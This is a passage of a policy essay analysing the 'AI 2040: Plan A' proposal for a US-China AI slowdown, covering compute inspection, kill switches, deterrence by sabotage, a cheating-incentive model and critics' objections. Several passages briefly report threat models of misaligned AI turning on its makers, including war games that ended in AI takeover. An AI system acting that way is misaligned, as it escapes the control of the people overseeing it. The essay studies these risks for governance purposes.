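In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which drafted the domestic pacing rules discussed earlier, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen, one of its authors, wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

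The plan starts with each country declaring its AI data centres and letting the other inspect them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo says that large data centres hold about 99% of the compute that matters for AI progress. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the group expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. That is optimistic, because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that public information would leave about 5% of chips unaccounted for, and inspectors would have to find most of these to reach 98.5%.

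Even 1.5% of the world's frontier AI chips is about 300,000. If a state somehow gathered them in one place, and each matched an H100, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over two hours and 10^27 in about three months, enough to break any of the training limits above. Plan A can tolerate this because it relies on relative speed. The open projects would have about 65 times as much compute as the hidden project, and Alexander reports the group's calculation that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

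Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to get there in a few months. This is a good reply to people who would rather have no agreement, but it is less useful against people who want a stricter one, because the hidden cluster is just as dangerous however fast the giant data centres are.

The second part of Plan A is public research. *total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's wording: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Companies would publish how they train their models, and logs of activity in their research data centres would appear online in real time. Customers' conversations and the models' internal numbers would stay private. Kokotajlo doesn't trust ordinary auditors to monitor the companies, because a company could misbehave between their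 visits or pass off dangerous training as safety research. Rival companies would have the expertise to notice and a reason to complain. Some of his co-authors thought normal auditing would probably be enough. He thinks full publication is perhaps the part of the plan least likely to happen.

Publication would also give every new method to anyone with hidden chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post wanted instead to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and to keep Chinese and American officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that if someone then discovered a very efficient algorithm, both governments would have it, and either could run it in secret.

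The third part deals with the agreement's collapse. Countries that left after several years would have far more compute than when they joined, and could race faster. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. One method is a kill switch, under which each country's chips would need a regular code from the other to keep working. A cruder method is for the United States to build its data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's sites without attacking the other's home territory. Kokotajlo would use both methods and is open to other host countries.

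Much competition would continue under this arrangement. In the story, training stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers install the monitoring equipment. Companies then train and sell new models below a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

### Sabotage without a treaty

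Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not depend on an agreement. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced MAIM, argues that this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

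One attraction of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that no state would have to sign anything or admit inspectors. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that MAIM's threat of destruction works only if states can see each other's progress, which is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. A government might wait too long for good evidence, or act on poor evidence and bomb a data center used for something harmless, such as recommending films. Plan A keeps the threat but gives each side much better information about when to carry it out.

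| Design | What it forbids | What it allows | Competition that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Existing models; small training runs | Price, service and applications |
| Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Larger training runs | New models the size of DeepSeek's R1 | Better methods within the limit |
| Limit of 10^27 FLOP | Larger training runs | Models up to ten times California's threshold | Almost all of it, until projects reach the limit |
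| Plan A | Very fast automated AI research; secret research | New data centres; new models below a rising ceiling | Products, costs and amount of compute |
| MAIM | Nothing in writing | Whatever rivals choose not to sabotage | All of it, under threat of attack |

### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if the other side catches it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth

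(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

on average. Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which means

*p* ≥ *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 3 and *L* = 2, inspectors need at least a 60% chance of catching a cheat. If the penalty *L* stays at 2, they need 80% when the prize *G* is 8, 90% when it is 18, and 98% when it is 98. A state that expected superintelligence to bring permanent military dominance would put *G* very high, so an agreement would need either near-perfect detection or a penalty that grew with the prize.

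The formula assumes that a state which catches a cheat will punish it. Tom Davidson, one of Plan A's critics, doubts this, as his argument appears in the 80,000 Hours interview. If China cheated and the United States destroyed its data centres, China would destroy the American ones in return, and Washington might decide to put up with the cheating. If the victim punishes a proven violation only with probability *q*, and the cheat otherwise keeps its gain, the condition becomes

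*p* × *q* ≥ *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 3, *L* = 2 and a 70% chance of punishment, the required detection rate rises from 60% to 86%. With a 50% chance of punishment, even certain detection is not enough.

This affects one of Kokotajlo's main reasons for thinking that Plan A would last, which is that each year of new data centres gives both countries more to lose from a collapse. In the formula, raising *L* from 2 to 20 cuts the required detection rate from 60% to 13%. But the punishing country would lose its own data centres too. If it would carry out the punishment only one time in ten, even perfect detection would not be enough. Kokotajlo accepts part of this. He wants destruction to be so damaging that nobody threatens it over a tariff, and he expects that states would let moderately frightening projects go ahead.

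Fear that a rival is cheating can also lead a state to cheat. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival is secretly racing, and puts the harm from losing such a race at 10. If racing too would avert that loss, undetected cheating is worth another 2, so *G* rises from 3 to 5 and the required detection rate rises to 71%. Inspections help in two ways, by catching cheats and by lowering the government's estimate of the chance that its rival is racing.

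Whether a government expects superintelligence to obey it matters even more. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI would turn on its makers under present race conditions. Suppose a secret superintelligence would be worth 10 to its owner if it obeyed and minus 10 if it didn't. If the two outcomes were equally likely, its expected value would be zero and the agreement would need no inspectors. If the chance of obedience were 90%, its expected value would be 8, and with *L* = 2 inspectors would need to catch 80% of cheats. Progress in alignment would therefore make cheating more tempting. Kokotajlo describes a scenario like this, in which a new American president, encouraged by several years of safety research, lets companies go ahead. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies over them, and can only hope that the president is right.

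The formula also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing an honest country, the chance of at least one false accusation in a decade would be 40%. No sensible government would destroy data centres on the first accusation, but each demand for further proof gives a country that is cheating more time.

The time left to respond may matter most, since catching a cheat after it has won is useless. A navy in the 1920s that discovered a rival's extra battleship halfway through construction could still respond. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that under Plan A a single secret project could have superintelligence within a week. Annual inspections would be pointless against a project that fast, and two governments probably couldn't even agree in a week on what they had seen.

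### A prize that grows while the agreement lasts

Forethought uses "dry tinder" to mean the compute that would pile up while governments held back the methods for using it. A defector could apply all the banned techniques at once to a much larger stock of chips. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, there would be 39 times as much after four years. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and perhaps only a month away in 2033. Forethought adds that more companies and countries would have enough chips and software to try it, and each would have reason to fear that another would go first.

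Davidson would reverse the plan, stopping the growth of compute and letting algorithms improve. If the agreement then broke down, anyone who wanted to race at full speed would first have to build data centres. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with a version that banned new data centres. He still prefers his own plan because chips, unlike algorithms, can be destroyed. He also thinks that new methods are more likely than larger models to break existing safety techniques, and that safe AI may need much more compute. With plenty of spare chips, developers could still use a method that is easy to supervise but ten times less efficient.

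Davidson's version looks sounder for two states that distrust each other, because a rival would see the new data centres going up and have some warning. But better algorithms would help hidden chips too. At the rate of improvement assumed above, 300,000 hidden chips could do two years from now what would take 2.4 million today. Under an agreement of this kind, the two states would have to find nearly all the existing chips at the start, or slow algorithmic progress as well.

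The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Around ten began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in about two of those ten, the players limited compute without being able to see how anyone used it. Alignment research made little progress, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Three or four of the other games ended with most of the world's data centres shut down by agreement while the United States, China or both ran a small secret project. These games suggest that a state might sincerely want an agreement and still keep a secret programme as insurance, though they can't show how often real governments would cheat.

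### Who would keep the lead?

All of this assumes that the two governments could agree on terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats a shared interest as if it were a bargain. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about which of them should be ahead. The plan would appeal to China because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably reject it for the same reasons. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Monitoring can reveal a violation, but it can't give a country a reason to keep accepting terms it has come to dislike. The naval treaties ended in much this way because Japan increasingly resented the 60% ratio.

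Kokotajlo replies that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute, which the agreement would lock in. He suspects that Chinese intelligence already gets most of the algorithms, and he considers the exact terms negotiable. The compute lead would matter less than it does now, because both countries would be under the same ceiling on capability. Extra chips would let American companies run more copies of their models, or run them faster, but not build better ones. That would still be a large economic advantage, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon would accept it in exchange for the technical lead.

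Kokotajlo does not expect China to want a deal now, because he thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control seriously and believe time is on their side. They might change their minds if they came to see the danger or concluded that they could not catch up. Friedman objects that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an arrangement that exposed military research and limited the Party's power. His objection seems right, and Plan A has no good answer beyond offering better terms.

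Chip smuggling is a more practical obstacle. If Beijing does not know where all the smuggled chips in China are, it can't prove that none of them are in a secret project, even if it is acting in good faith. Kokotajlo therefore favors either properly enforcing the American export controls or repealing them. He thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely so far.

Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres in the United States. Congress makes the laws, courts protect property, states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He says Plan A gives the United States Chinese-style command over industry and China American-style openness. The lenders and landlords behind the data-centre build-out would also have claims.

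Kokotajlo has partly conceded this point. He now thinks the plan should have shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it, which would be more plausible and make the American offer more credible. He also notes how quickly the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to blocking Anthropic's models. That episode shows that a government can change policy quickly, but keeping two models off the market for a few weeks takes far less authority than telling companies to build their next data centres in Mongolia.

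Friedman's sharpest objection is that those exposed sites could make a crisis more dangerous. Countries can hide nuclear missiles in submarines, where they would survive a surprise attack, but a data centre in Mongolia would be an easy target. In a crisis, its owner might rush to use it before losing it, and the rival might seize it because of a false alarm. Kokotajlo admits that such a crisis would be very frightening, but argues that Chinese missiles aimed at data centres outside Washington would be worse. Kill switches would solve part of the problem, because China could withhold its codes even after losing its own data centres, so the United States would gain little by striking first. But a country would still be tempted to start a forbidden training run before the codes stopped, especially if a week was enough to finish it.

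It is also unclear what would count as cheating. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A only half a deal because it explains in detail how to make compute visible and destructible but includes no real decision procedures. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* stresses that the deal does not create a global central planner. Each country would regulate its own companies, and others would object, bargain or threaten. Kokotajlo imagines a Chinese company developing AI that learns continually on the job. The United States calls it dangerous, China calls it fine, and the two argue about tariffs and the Olympics. This arrangement avoids giving one body power over all AI, but inspectors could see everything and still have no violation to report. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is much cruder, but both sides would know when someone had crossed it.

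Plan A does not claim that it is likely to happen. The 80,000 Hours page puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo cites a risk of total catastrophe of roughly 15% even if it happens. According to Friedman, individual authors gave 3 to 15%, and their analysis found a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is a little over 6% a year. At that rate, an agreement would have only a 14% chance of staying intact for 30 years, which is a problem for anyone who wants to halt AI for decades.

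Alexander cites the same worry as a reason for Plan A to keep moving. The START treaty and its successor limited nuclear weapons for decades, but the arrangement broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Scher and colleagues could answer that a ban on large training runs would be simpler to keep than Plan A, so the 6% may not apply to it. Kokotajlo says he might prefer a shutdown if he became convinced such deals could last for decades.

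### What governments have agreed so far

Friedman would start with narrow steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers, visits to declared civilian data centres, and some relief from export controls in return. The talks of 2026 are closer to this than to either grand design. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help in a false alarm, when each side would need to ask the other quickly what had happened. The American government is not seeking a halt, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected a pause.

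Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found that no written statement released after the talks included this.

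On November 30 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

As announced, none of these initiatives limits chips, data centres or training runs, or requires countries to declare them. The British proposal comes closest, because independent checks could one day extend to data centres. As a first step towards declaring compute, the American and Chinese governments could use their existing dialogue to exchange lists of their largest AI data centres. This would reveal little, since satellites can already find most sites of that size. Each government could compare the other's list with its own intelligence before deciding whether to discuss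 limits.
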